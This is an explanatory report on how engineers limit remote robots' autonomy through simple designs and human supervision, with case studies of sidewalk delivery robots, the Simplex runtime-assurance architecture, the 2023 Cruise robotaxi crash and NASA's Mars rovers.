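# Limiting the autonomy of remote robots through simplicity and human supervision

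## What remote robots are and why their autonomy is limited

A remote robot is a machine that acts in the physical world while the person responsible for it is somewhere else. Examples include Mars rovers, driverless taxis, undersea inspection vehicles and the six-wheeled robots that deliver takeaway meals along city sidewalks. The people who build and regulate these machines limit what the robots may do on their own by keeping them simple enough to predict or by having a person supervise them from a distance. Both methods make the robots slower, more expensive or more limited in reach, and supervision is also limited by how many robots one person can supervise well.

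### Who decides at the curb

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a street crossing where a parked van hides part of the road. Starship, which runs such robots, calls road crossings the most complex part of their work because fast vehicles can approach from different directions. A person or a machine must decide whether the road is clear, and then how the wheels should turn.

In *teleoperation* a person does both, watching through the robot's cameras and driving it across movement by movement. This report uses *operator* for anyone who drives, supervises or advises one or more remote robots. In *supervisory control* the operator sets a goal (this address, by this route), watches, and steps in when something goes wrong, while the software on board picks a gap in the traffic and steers through it. In *remote assistance* the operator has a narrower role. The robot stops and sends a question, such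 as whether it may pass the van on the left, and the operator answers or suggests a course. The robot controls its own movement throughout, so its software can still hold it at the curb if a car appears. Under full autonomy the software decides everything without an operator. An *intervention* is any occasion when an operator changes, approves or takes over what a robot does, however long it lasts.

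Companies mix these arrangements and change them over time. R&D World, a trade magazine, contrasted three American sidewalk fleets: Coco Robotics relied on remote operators, Starship aimed for more than 99 percent autonomy with remote assistance in reserve, and Serve Robotics wanted its robots to handle most situations alone inside defined zones. In February 2026, Coco announced a model that runs without remote drivers, according to *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026). Control can also shift during a single trip. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which software handles routine sidewalk and a remote operator takes over at a crowded crosswalk or a blocked path.

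### Where supervisory control came from

Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory built the first modern teleoperators just after 1945. These were mechanical arms for handling radioactive material from outside a sealed cell. According to Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, electric links and closed-circuit television then let the operator sit any distance away. This introduced *latency*, the delay between a robot and its operator caused by distance and the network. An operator who moves a control and sees nothing happen tends to move it further and overshoot. Laboratory experiments had demonstrated this problem by 1965. People could cope by making a small move, waiting for the picture to catch up, and moving again, but this is slow. If the arm also sends forces back to the operator's hand, the delayed forces make the system unstable. Crandall and Goodrich's *Experiments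 in Adjustable Autonomy* gives the round-trip delay as about five seconds for the Moon and around 45 minutes for Mars.

To deal with delay, Massachusetts Institute of Technology engineers Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* that a computer at the robot's end make limited decisions while being "supervised from home base". This works because delay causes problems when it falls inside a control loop, the cycle of sensing, correcting and sensing again. If the robot runs that loop on board, only goals and reports have to travel between it and the operator, and those can arrive late without disrupting control. Sheridan adds that the arrangement helped even when the delay was negligible, since a remote operator is often too slow to prevent a collision or catch a slipping object.

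A manipulator system from the same university in the late 1970s shows how an operator and a robot can divide the work. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the gripper on the nut once and recorded a short program. The arm would grasp the nut, make half a turn and pull. If it met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm went back for another half turn. If it met less, the nut was free and control returned to the operator. The operator chose the nut and the method, and could press a stop button or grab the control stick at any point.

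*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced the field's best-known scale of automation, which has ten levels. At level one the person does the whole job. At level five the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level six it carries the action out unless the person stops it in time. At level ten the computer decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell anyone. The difference between levels five and six is large for a remote robot because, if the radio link drops, a level-five robot stands still while a level-six robot goes ahead.

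Using the scale to give a whole robot one number is misleading. The delivery robot drives straight down the sidewalk at roughly level ten but may cross the road at level five, and a person decided weeks earlier, on a map, which streets it can use. Averaging these levels would be meaningless. Percentages of distance have the same problem. Murphy (2019), in *Telesystems*, a set of textbook lectures, describes a car from Carnegie Mellon University that crossed the United States in the 1990s and covered about 98 percent of the way autonomously, with people taking over for parts such as getting on and off the interstate. Ramps account for much more of the difficulty than their tiny share of the mileage.

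The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in 2012. In a briefing on its study of autonomy, the board recommended that the Pentagon stop trying to define levels of autonomy and instead identify which cognitive functions it delegates to the human and which to the computer. It is useful to read "limited autonomy" the same way, as meaning that somebody has withheld particular decisions from the machine, and to ask which decisions those are.

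### The argument for withholding decisions

Complex software will meet situations that nobody tested. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a street corner, such as whether it is raining or a signal is broken, already make more than a million combinations, and variables such as a vehicle's speed add more. Straube, Hoyer and colleagues, who build robots for space and the deep sea, assume in *The Challenge of Autonomy* (2023) that technical systems will always make errors, partly because they must sometimes act on ambiguous sensor data. They argue that neural networks make this worse because the basis for a decision lies in the strengths of a great many connections, where engineers cannot easily read it.

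The fact that robots can't be tested in every situation proves less than it seems to. Human drivers aren't tested in every situation either, and a company whose robots have driven enough miles can measure how often they fail without listing every way they might. But those miles don't show what the next rare failure will be, which matters more when no one is standing next to the robot.

Human "safety pilots" monitor Coco's delivery robots, according to the OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026), but they work from a screen and cannot physically move a robot that breaks down. On January 15, 2026, one of these robots stalled on railroad tracks in Miami and stayed there for about 15 minutes until a passenger train destroyed it. The company blamed a "rare hardware failure", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026). Fox Business'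 *SEE IT* (2026) reported that a bystander told Storyful that a nearby delivery driver had contacted Coco to say where the robot was, minutes before the train came.

A robot's errors can injure people and damage vehicles and tracks, and much of that harm can't be undone, whereas somebody can restore a document that software has garbled. Nobody was hurt in the Miami collision between a train and a robot, because the robot was much smaller than the train. Patronis (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to the federal crash investigator that he could imagine a far more severe collision.

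A person can catch some of these errors, and a very simple rule can catch others. Crandall and Goodrich's laboratory robots had such a rule. Their steering software combined the operator's instruction with sonar readings to choose a heading, and a separate check then predicted where that heading would take the robot. If the robot would soon leave the area that the sonar showed to be clear, the check vetoed the heading and the software had to choose again. The check did not depend on the robot's errand or on how the steering software had chosen the heading, so one can trust the check without trusting that software. However, it protected only against objects that the sonar could detect. A person is slower but can recognize a wider range of situations through a camera, such as a funeral procession or a police officer waving traffic back, even if no programmer thought of them.

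On this argument, a robot should therefore not make some decisions itself, especially those where an error would be grave and a check is available. This assumes that withholding a decision does less harm than the errors it prevents, an unstated premise that accounts for most of the disagreement. An afternoon's delay is minor compared with damage to a rover that nobody can repair, but even a minute's delay may matter for a taxi in traffic.

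### Simplicity and supervision

Engineers can simplify a robot by giving it fewer functions. They can also set *operating limits*, which confine it to certain places, speeds, loads and conditions, and give it a *fallback*, a simple action such as stopping that it takes when it cannot continue safely. For road vehicles, engineers call the state that the fallback aims for the *minimal risk condition*. Starship's *Robots and road users* (2022) describes these methods in practice. The company maps each delivery area in advance, and its robots cross roads only at places marked on the map. Their sensors detect moving objects up to 90 meters away. If one is near, the robot waits, and if one appears after the robot has started to cross, the robot backs up to where it started.

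Simplicity can make a robot less efficient. Straube and colleagues recount that the first robot mowers drove until they met a signal wire, turned by a random angle and drove on. They cut the grass very inefficiently, but people knew what to expect from them. Commercial pressure works against such simplicity. Coco's 2026 model may leave the sidewalk for streets and bike lanes where the law allows, at up to 13 miles per hour. The company loosened these operating limits in the same launch in which it removed the robot's remote drivers.

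Supervising several robots divides the operator's attention. Crandall and Goodrich described how turning from robot A to robot B adds a delay to A's control loop, as distance does. They called this neglect and sketched how each kind of robot's effectiveness changes with it. A teleoperated robot can be highly effective, but its effectiveness drops sharply once the operator looks away. A fully autonomous robot is less effective than a teleoperated robot with the operator's full attention, but its effectiveness stays constant under neglect. Robots that follow a few waypoints set by the operator lie between the two.

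*Neglect time* is how long an operator can leave a robot alone before its performance drops below a set level. *Interaction time* is how long the operator must then attend to the robot to restore its performance, and *waiting time* is how long a robot waits when it needs attention. Together, these times determine *fan-out*, the number of robots one operator can run effectively at once.

Crandall and Goodrich also offer a rule of thumb that as a robot's autonomy rises, the range of tasks it can handle shrinks. This implies that a narrow job makes a robot safer to leave alone. Simple robots therefore need less supervision, but they still need some, because a simple robot that meets something outside its rules can only stop, and then somebody has to get it going again. Sheridan argued long ago for keeping people involved because so many remote tasks are unpredictable or come up only once.

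Human supervision cannot replace simplicity, because people take over badly at short notice. Murphy calls this the out-of-the-loop problem. The more a machine does by itself, the harder it is for a person to step in quickly and correctly. She gives the example of DarkStar, an unmanned American aircraft that crashed. Its satellite link had a seven-second lag, and its displays were better suited to engineers looking for faults after a flight than to a pilot during one. Murphy says the experts on the ground could not possibly have taken control in time. She thinks operators should always be able to drive a robot by hand, but that nobody should rely on this as "Plan B" without designing a smooth handover. Such designs often lack a simple fallback, such as having the robot bring itself to a safe stop, which would give the operator time to take over.

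### When stopping is the hazard

Human operators are slow, cost money and make mistakes. According to Murphy, teleoperators see the world as if through a keyhole, lose their link to the robot and get tired, and managers respond by adding more operators. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) presented autonomy as, among other things, a way to reduce operators' mental load, and the board thought the Pentagon was using too little of it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*. On this view, limiting autonomy costs money and shifts risk from the software to a tired operator with a poor camera angle.

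A robot standing still can also put people in danger. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane avenue when she found a Starship robot motionless on the curb cut, the small ramp she needed to get off the road. In her account, excerpted by the National Center on Disability and Journalism (NCDJ), the light turned green for traffic while she was still in the street, and she had to force her chair up the curb beside the ramp. Girma (2020), who is deafblind, wrote of a robot that halted about a foot from her guide dog's nose and stayed there. A runner's video broadcast in ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) shows several Coco robots blocking a sidewalk in September 2026.

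These are single incidents, so they don't show how often this happens, but they do show that stopping is not safe everywhere. The Pittsburgh robot had not obviously malfunctioned. According to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019), Starship's robots waited in the curb ramps for a chance to cross. They were designed to be cautious in this way. The university suspended the tests and resumed them after Starship changed its software, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*. Designers therefore need to plan a fallback as carefully as the behavior it interrupts, including where the robot stops, for how long, and who else needs the space.

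This answers the sharper form of the objection better than it answers the objection that people are slow and costly, which only measurement can settle. One question is whether a simple controller can catch a complex one's errors without giving up most of the complex one's speed. Others are how many robots one person can supervise before the work suffers, whether that number holds when a whole fleet needs help at once, and how often the person gives the wrong answer. A newer question is whether a robot that learns can detect when it faces a situation it can't handle. Lawmakers have begun to write rules on how many robots one person may supervise, so it also matters what measurements were available to them.

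## A simple controller that overrules a complex one

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed making complex software more robust by pairing it with a simple controller, a design known as the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation under Sha, described it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It suits remote robots because the simple controller overrules the complex software on board, in a fraction of a second, whether or not an operator is watching.

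### Checking the result instead of the reasoning

Sha explained the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Bubble sort, which swaps neighboring items until a list is in order, is slow but short enough to prove correct. Suppose someone also has a much faster sorting program that nobody can verify. Sha's system runs the fast program first, inside a wrapper that lets it move items but not add, change or delete them. A small verified check then tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, bubble sort sorts the list. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons and bubble sort takes up to about half a million, so the protection adds little computation when nothing goes wrong.

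A robot's commands are harder to check than a sorted list because there is often no way to tell whether "turn left four degrees" is correct. Sha's solution was to check what state the command would leave the robot in. The 2025 paper *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* lists the parts this requires: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them runs the machine. In each cycle, the high-performance controller proposes a command and the monitor predicts the resulting state. If the safe controller could still bring the robot back to safety from that state, the command goes to the motors. If not, the monitor rejects the command and the safe controller takes over.

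This design depends on the *recoverable region*, the set of positions and speeds from which the safe controller, if it took over, would bring the robot to safety without doing harm on the way. This region is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. For example, a robot moving at full speed half a meter from a wall hasn't hit anything, but it is already too close to stop in time.

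The untrusted component can also be a person. One of Sha's examples is a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves more painkiller and must stay safe whatever they press. The same monitor could therefore veto a tired operator's commands to a remote robot.

The safe controller can be large. Sha's main real-world case is the Boeing 777, which has newly written flight software and a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. The new software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle. Sha counted the backup as simple because airlines had flown with those control laws for more than 25 years. On this view, simplicity depends on how much of a program still needs checking, so a long program that engineers have fully verified also counts as simple.

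### The last moment to brake

Suppose a delivery robot is moving toward a lamppost at 2 meters per second, a fast walk. Its safe controller can only brake in a straight line until the robot stops. The stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes engage and *a* is the deceleration. If the brakes engage 0.3 seconds after the monitor's signal and then slow the robot by 2 meters per second every second, the robot rolls 0.6 meters during the delay and 1.0 meter while braking, 1.6 meters in all.

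The robot reaches the edge of its recoverable region when the lamppost is 1.6 meters ahead, but the monitor has to act sooner. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot covers 0.2 meters between checks, and the distance sensor might be wrong by another 0.2 meters. The monitor must therefore switch at the first check that shows less than 2.0 meters, about one second before the robot would reach the post.

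| Speed and surface | Rolls during delay | Brakes over | Stopping distance | Monitor switches at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s, dry | 0.6 m | 1.0 m | 1.6 m | 2.0 m |
| 2 m/s, wet (half the braking) | 0.6 m | 2.0 m | 2.6 m | 3.0 m |
| 4 m/s, dry | 1.2 m | 4.0 m | 5.2 m | 5.8 m |
| 6 m/s, dry | 1.8 m | 9.0 m | 10.8 m | 11.6 m |

Coco's 2026 robot has a top speed of 13 miles per hour, or about six meters per second. Tripling the speed makes the stopping distance almost seven times as long, so limiting speed or weight in advance leaves less for the monitor to do.

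The guarantee can fail on a wet surface. If rain halves the braking and the monitor still uses the dry figure, it switches at 2.0 meters and the robot hits the post at about 1.1 meters per second. The monitor and the brakes have both worked as designed, but the design assumed a dry road. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha noted in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change how a machine moves, so a Simplex design made for the healthy machine may not work for the damaged one. Sha also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, and that the simple controller always runs on time and works under every fault the designers have assumed, so the proof does not cover unexpected faults.

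Designers could make the monitor assume a wet road at all times. It would then switch at 3.0 meters on dry days too, and would more often stop a robot whose main controller was about to steer around the post. Such a false alarm adds little delay by itself. Braking from 2 meters per second and speeding up again at the same rate loses one second, so with one false alarm every 100 meters, a stretch that should take 50 seconds takes 51. But if an operator has to look at the robot before it may restart, and that takes 30 seconds, the same stretch takes 81 seconds and the robot's average speed falls by 38 percent. These numbers are invented, but the delay caused by a cautious monitor probably depends mostly on what has to happen after the stop.

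### Machine-learned controllers and aircraft

Sha's design has become more useful as robots have come to rely on neural networks, which engineers can rarely verify. Engineers now usually call the general approach *runtime assurance*, meaning that they check the system while it runs as well as, or instead of, proving it safe beforehand. In aviation, the standards organization ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents runtime assurance as an alternative way to meet safety requirements for components not developed to traditional aerospace standards, including ones bought off the shelf. An earlier title of the standard mentioned only unmanned aircraft, but the 2021 title drops the word "unmanned". Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff of Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, described the thinking behind the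 revision.

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), testing and verification can't rule out every surprise from a learning system, but they can help in designing the monitor. Tests show how the system fails and where to set thresholds, and verification produces rules that the monitor can enforce.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a trial with a wheeled robot that had to follow a path under a controller that had learned by imitating examples. The robot also had several safe controllers, and as conditions changed, the system worked out which of them could recover the robot and from where. The researchers tested the system in a mathematical simulation, then in a more realistic one whose physics differed from their model, and finally on a real robot. The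 system kept the robot safe when they injected faults, and it shielded the learned controller.

That is good evidence that the switch works on hardware, for one task and for the kinds of fault the researchers injected. The same paper also explains that the fast controller in a Simplex system can have only as much freedom as the certified recoverable region allows, which limits performance. If engineers can prove safety only for a small region, the safe controller takes over in many situations that were never dangerous. Choosing among several safe controllers can enlarge the region. The main alternative, a safety filter that adjusts commands by solving an optimization problem as the robot moves, can make the robot chatter, or jitter rapidly between commands.

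A robot can also stay safe at every step and still fail at its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such monitors check for collisions or for the vehicle leaving the drivable area, but not whether it can still reach its checkpoints, keep out of restricted zones and finish within its remaining budget. A delivery robot could avoid every pedestrian and still end up with a flat battery on the wrong side of a highway, where somebody would have to fetch it.

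### Simple robots without supervision

Rodney Brooks and Anita Flynn, roboticists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted simple robots for a very different purpose: exploring planets with no control from the ground. *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control* (1989) proposed sending large numbers of mass-produced robots weighing one or two kilograms each. Brooks and Flynn argued that removing ground control would make the robots more reliable, writing that "simplicity increases reliability." A rover that senses force can react at once instead of waiting minutes or hours for each correction from the ground. Without operators, it also needs much less communications equipment, and nobody has to maintain the link.

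They had built such machines, including Tom and Jerry, two toy cars whose whole control program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. Genghis, a six-legged walking robot weighing less than a kilogram, took twelve weeks to design and build. It had no map or planner. Each leg followed a few rules of its own, such as swinging forward when raised, and together these rules produced walking.

Brooks and Flynn built their robots in layers, and a newer layer with something to do could suppress an older, simpler one. When one of Genghis's legs met unexpected resistance on a pile of books, for example, a later behavior overrode the basic command to the leg. Simplex instead gives authority to the simple part. An earlier robot, Allen, was closer to Simplex in one respect, because its reflex to halt when something was directly ahead kept working regardless of what the higher layers were doing.

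The case for using many robots is strong when their failures are harmless. A dead rover on an empty planet hurts nobody, so Brooks and Flynn could reasonably count only the successes. If each of ten rovers has an even chance of working, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 99.9 percent. On a sidewalk, however, adding robots increases the risk to the public. If each of 100 robots independently has a 1 percent chance of injuring someone in a year, the chance of at least one injury is 63 percent.

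Simple rules don't guarantee behavior that anyone chose. The robot Herbert wandered around offices collecting empty soda cans, and its hand closed whenever something broke a beam of light between its fingers. This let people hand it a can, but the hand would close in the same way if anything else broke the beam. A rule like this is easy to read, but it is much harder to foresee everything it will do in a busy office. Simplicity makes a robot easier to control only if somebody has also decided what the robot must never do and built in something to enforce that decision.

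### The Cruise crash

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on, dragging the person underneath. This second movement was a fallback that Cruise had designed to get a car out of traffic after a collision.

Most of the public detail comes from investigators Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) submitted to California's utilities regulator a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors and that its report did not cover that company's internal discussions. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and did not review the company's safety culture. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, advised readers to assume that both documents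 showed Cruise in the best possible light. But there is little reason to doubt their account of the second movement, which is damaging to Cruise and matches the sequence in the 2024 *Consent Order* of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

The pedestrian was crossing against the signal and had stopped in the next lane when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. When she landed in its lane, the taxi was traveling at 18.4 miles per hour and was 6.55 meters from where it later hit her. Using a calculation much like the one in the lamppost example, Exponent found that this moment, 0.78 seconds before impact, was the last at which braking could have prevented the second collision. The taxi sent its braking command about half a second later.

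Exponent thought a human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either, because people need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect. Koopman replied that the taxi had earlier warnings. It had tracked her until she stopped in front of the Nissan, and almost two seconds before the Nissan struck her, its predictions for the two were consistent with a collision. The software considered only whether either would get in the taxi's way. A more cautious taxi could have been going slower by the time the Nissan struck her.

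After the impact, the taxi took 1.78 seconds to stop. It started moving again one-twentieth of a second later, reached 7.7 miles per hour and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

Two errors led to this, according to the analysis Cruise filed. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected only a raised leg just before the impact, so the collision software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The software would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for a side impact it ordered the car to stop in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software rejected the car's position and looked for another place to stop.

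Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault. The software had also stopped classifying the object as a person, but this made no difference, because Cruise's rules treated any object that wasn't a vehicle or otherwise large as a vulnerable road user. The designers had thus chosen a cautious default for what the car had hit, but not for where it was. Koopman notes that the industry's definition of the minimal risk condition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the least risky option.

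Sha's proof has the same gap, because it protects against a bad command from the complex controller only if the monitor has the robot's state right. A fallback that relies on the main system's assessment of the situation can fail at the same time as that system. Cruise's pullover was a poor candidate for a safe controller for this reason. It needed an accurate map, a clear path and a correct account of the collision, and it relied for these on the same sensors and software that had just lost track of the pedestrian.

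A much cruder check ended the dragging. Her body resisted the car's motion, the left front wheel slipped, and after a few seconds the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others. The software wrongly classified this as a mechanical problem and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. Koopman notes that the dragging might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The wheel check didn't use the lidar or the map, so it worked even though the software hadn't detected that anyone was under the car.

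### Staying put and asking first

Cruise's own remedy was a software update for its 950 driverless systems that, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), would have kept the taxi stationary on October 2. Cruise estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles at the time of the crash. At those rates, a fleet had a 61 to 95 percent chance of driving that far without encountering the problem, so a good record over 5 million miles would be very weak evidence that this fallback was safe.

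Standing still also causes problems. Cruise had already faced heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked streets, and Koopman suspects that this pressure helps explain why the taxi pulled over so quickly. Designers should weigh the risk of maiming someone by moving against the risk of needlessly blocking a lane for some minutes. If they think dragging a person is as bad as 10,000 needlessly blocked lanes, the car should move only when the chance of someone being underneath is below 1 in 10,000. Software that had just hit a person-sized object and then lost track of it had no basis for an estimate that low. Koopman's rule is stricter and easier to apply. The car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be under it.

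Whether "never move" is the right fallback depends on where the vehicle is. The delivery robot that stalled on the tracks in Miami needed to move, and so would a car that came to rest there after a collision. On an ordinary city street, stopping is the better default because a mistaken stop would most likely cause a traffic jam. NHTSA accepted the recall and closed its investigation in January 2025. By then, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise had gone out of business and none of its software was on public roads, so its cars will provide no further evidence on how well the simpler fallback works.

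Koopman's other proposal was to require a person's approval before a car moves again after a collision. The delay might have been short, since Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the pedestrian. One of them later described seeing her thrown onto the hood and hearing the bumps. If the car had waited for their approval, they would have had strong grounds to refuse. Exponent itself wrote that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

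The same assistants nevertheless described the crash as a "minor collision", according to the Quinn Emanuel report, and Cruise's incident team classed it that way for about two hours. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services, which learned of the crash from a bystander. When rescuers arrived, they had to ask the remote assistants to keep the car still. Cruise then left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA and paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. An approval step would probably have spared the pedestrian the second injury, but only if the person giving approval had the right video, enough time to watch it, and instructions to refuse when in doubt.

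## Mars rovers that follow plans checked on Earth

Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, who run NASA's Mars rovers, spend hours checking a plan before they send it, and they can't step in while the rover carries it out. Two of their rovers, Curiosity (landed 2012) and Perseverance (landed February 2021), are still driving. They are almost the same size, but Perseverance does far more of its own steering, so comparing them gives some idea of what a remote robot gains from autonomy.

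### Why nobody can drive a rover by hand

A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives an average distance of 225 million kilometers, or 12.5 minutes each way. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) gives the rovers' top speed as 4.2 centimeters per second. Even at that slow speed, if the signal took 20 minutes each way, an engineer who saw a rover heading for a hole would be looking at a picture taken 50 meters earlier, and the rover would drive another 50 meters before an order to stop arrived.

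Contact is also intermittent. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* explains that commands pass through NASA's Deep Space Network of large antennas and then through spacecraft orbiting Mars. The planners must send their work before the next orbiter passes over the rover, according to Mars Daily, and the rover generally has to stay still while communicating. A Martian day, or *sol*, is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so the rover's afternoon gradually moves from the engineers' working hours into their night. In some periods the results of a drive arrive too late for the next day's shift. Rankin and colleagues note that if the engineers always waited for these results, they could command a drive only every other day.

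### One planning day

At the start of each shift, an engineer checks the data from the last drive to see whether a fault stopped the rover early, whether all its wheels are on the ground, and whether the pictures show any hazard near or under it. They then give a "Go" or "No-Go" for more driving. Scientists and engineers schedule the day's drives, drilling and photographs using software that flags any plan needing too much time, power or data.

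Specialists called rover planners draw the rover's route on a three-dimensional map built from the latest pictures. Software turns the drawing into commands, and the planners simulate the drive and run further checks on the commands. They can see the ground well enough to set the path themselves for up to 30 meters. Beyond that, they place waypoints about 120 meters apart, and AutoNav, the rover's navigation software, steers between them. The team reviews the locked plan once more and transmits it. The process takes about six hours, according to Kivrak, a student who took part in the planning.

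The rover then has a few hours to drive. During a fast, month-long drive across a crater floor in spring 2022, the planners could never schedule more than four and a quarter hours of driving in one sol, because the motors are too cold in the morning and a low sun causes glare in the cameras. After each day's drive, the rover sends back its position and new pictures, which the next shift uses to plan.

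While the rover is moving, AutoNav maps the ground with stereo cameras and picks a path around rocks and steep slopes. Other software can choose rocks for the instruments to examine, as Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) describe. People choose the rover's destination and general route, and limit how steep a slope AutoNav may attempt. They also mark *keep-out zones* on its map, areas the rover must not enter, because AutoNav judges ground only by its shape and, according to NASA, can't detect hazards such as sand on its own. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out.

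The keep-out zones also determine when the rover stops. On the third sol of a weekend plan in March 2022, Perseverance had to pass between two craters that the planners had marked as keep-out zones. It had driven 470 meters since anyone on Earth had last confirmed its position, and its own position estimate had become steadily less certain. AutoNav could no longer find a path that was sure to miss both zones, so the rover stopped after 14 meters that sol, as the planners had expected it might. The rover lost most of a sol's driving, since it normally covered more than 200 meters per sol in that campaign, but stopping put nothing at risk because a parked rover on Mars doesn't obstruct anything.

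Engineers can leave the rover to drive for longer without confirming its position. In April 2022, they extended its route on successive days without knowing where along the earlier route it had stopped. Each new plan repeated the old waypoints, and the software used an onboard counter to track which ones the rover had already passed. The rover drove 699.9 meters over three sols this way. The engineers had checked the commands, which had to work from any point the rover might have reached.

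### What the rover gains

*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance passed Curiosity's total distance on May 28, 2025, after a third as many sols on Mars. The table combines figures from that paper with those of Rankin and colleagues. The shares of driving done autonomously come from IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance smashes autonomous driving record on Mars* (2026).

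| | Curiosity | Perseverance |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance per sol, landing to May 28, 2025 | 8 m | 24 m |
| Longest distance in any 31 sols, to April 2022 | 1,553 m | 5,063 m |
| Fewest sols needed to drive 5 km, to April 2022 | 240 | 31 |
| Share of driving done autonomously | 6.2% | about 90% |

The averages are low because a rover spends many sols parked beside a rock. Perseverance's longest drive in a single sol was 411.7 meters on June 19, 2025, and took about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). AutoNav steered for 403 of those meters. In October 2026, about five and a half years into its mission, Perseverance broke the record for total distance driven on another world, NASA (2026) announced. Opportunity had set the previous record of 45.16 kilometers over a 14-year mission.

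JPL engineers, quoted in IFLScience's *NASA releases video of Perseverance rover's record breaking drive on Mars*, say that the rover's software *evaluated the terrain* for about 90 percent of the distance. Maimone and colleagues report that, up to December 2025, the rover was free to pick its own way around obstacles for 75 percent of the distance and followed the path from Earth, whatever its cameras showed, for 23 percent. The 75 percent figure is the better measure of how much the rover decided for itself. The gap between 75 and 90 percent probably consists mostly of driving in which the software examined the ground but was not allowed to change course.

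Autonomy explains only part of the difference between the rovers. Curiosity's engineers made little use of its self-driving mode, partly because they had found damage to its wheels and partly because the scientists wanted to stop and take samples. Perseverance's mission plan allowed long drives between sites, and the scientists gave up most of their observations during the 2022 dash.

But the better software helped. Earlier rovers paused for about two minutes at each step to process pictures, so driving with obstacle avoidance was 4 to 10 times slower than following a path from Earth. Perseverance has a second computer that does this work while the wheels turn. Up to December 2025, it averaged 93 meters an hour when steering itself with AutoNav and 82 when following a path planned by people. People tend to take over on harder ground, so this doesn't prove that AutoNav is faster, but self-steering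 no longer slows the rover down much.

The planners also changed the route to suit the software. In 2022, the direct route to their destination was 2.4 kilometers long but crossed rocks and sand ripples, where AutoNav's cautious driving would have limited the rover to less than 50 meters on many sols. They chose a detour twice as long over ground that AutoNav had already shown it could cross at 200 to 250 meters a sol. Keeping a rover to such ground can save time as well as reduce risk.

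Some of the gain came from better scheduling rather than driving. Until October 2023, people fixed the start time of each of Perseverance's activities in advance. They could not predict exactly how long an activity would take or how much heating it would need, so they overestimated both, and the rover often sat idle with power to spare (JPL, 2024). *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes the On Board Planner, which now reschedules activities when they take more or less time than planned. The change raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10 percent, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). Delegating the scheduling was probably fairly safe, because people still choose the activities and a poor schedule is more likely to waste time than to wreck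 the rover.

### Why NASA delegates so little

In slides about robots for a lunar base, written before Perseverance landed, NASA gave two main reasons for its "very limited use of autonomy in space." There had been little need for it so far, and mission teams were unwilling to take the risk. According to the slides, NASA's research rovers on Earth had much more autonomy than anything it had flown.

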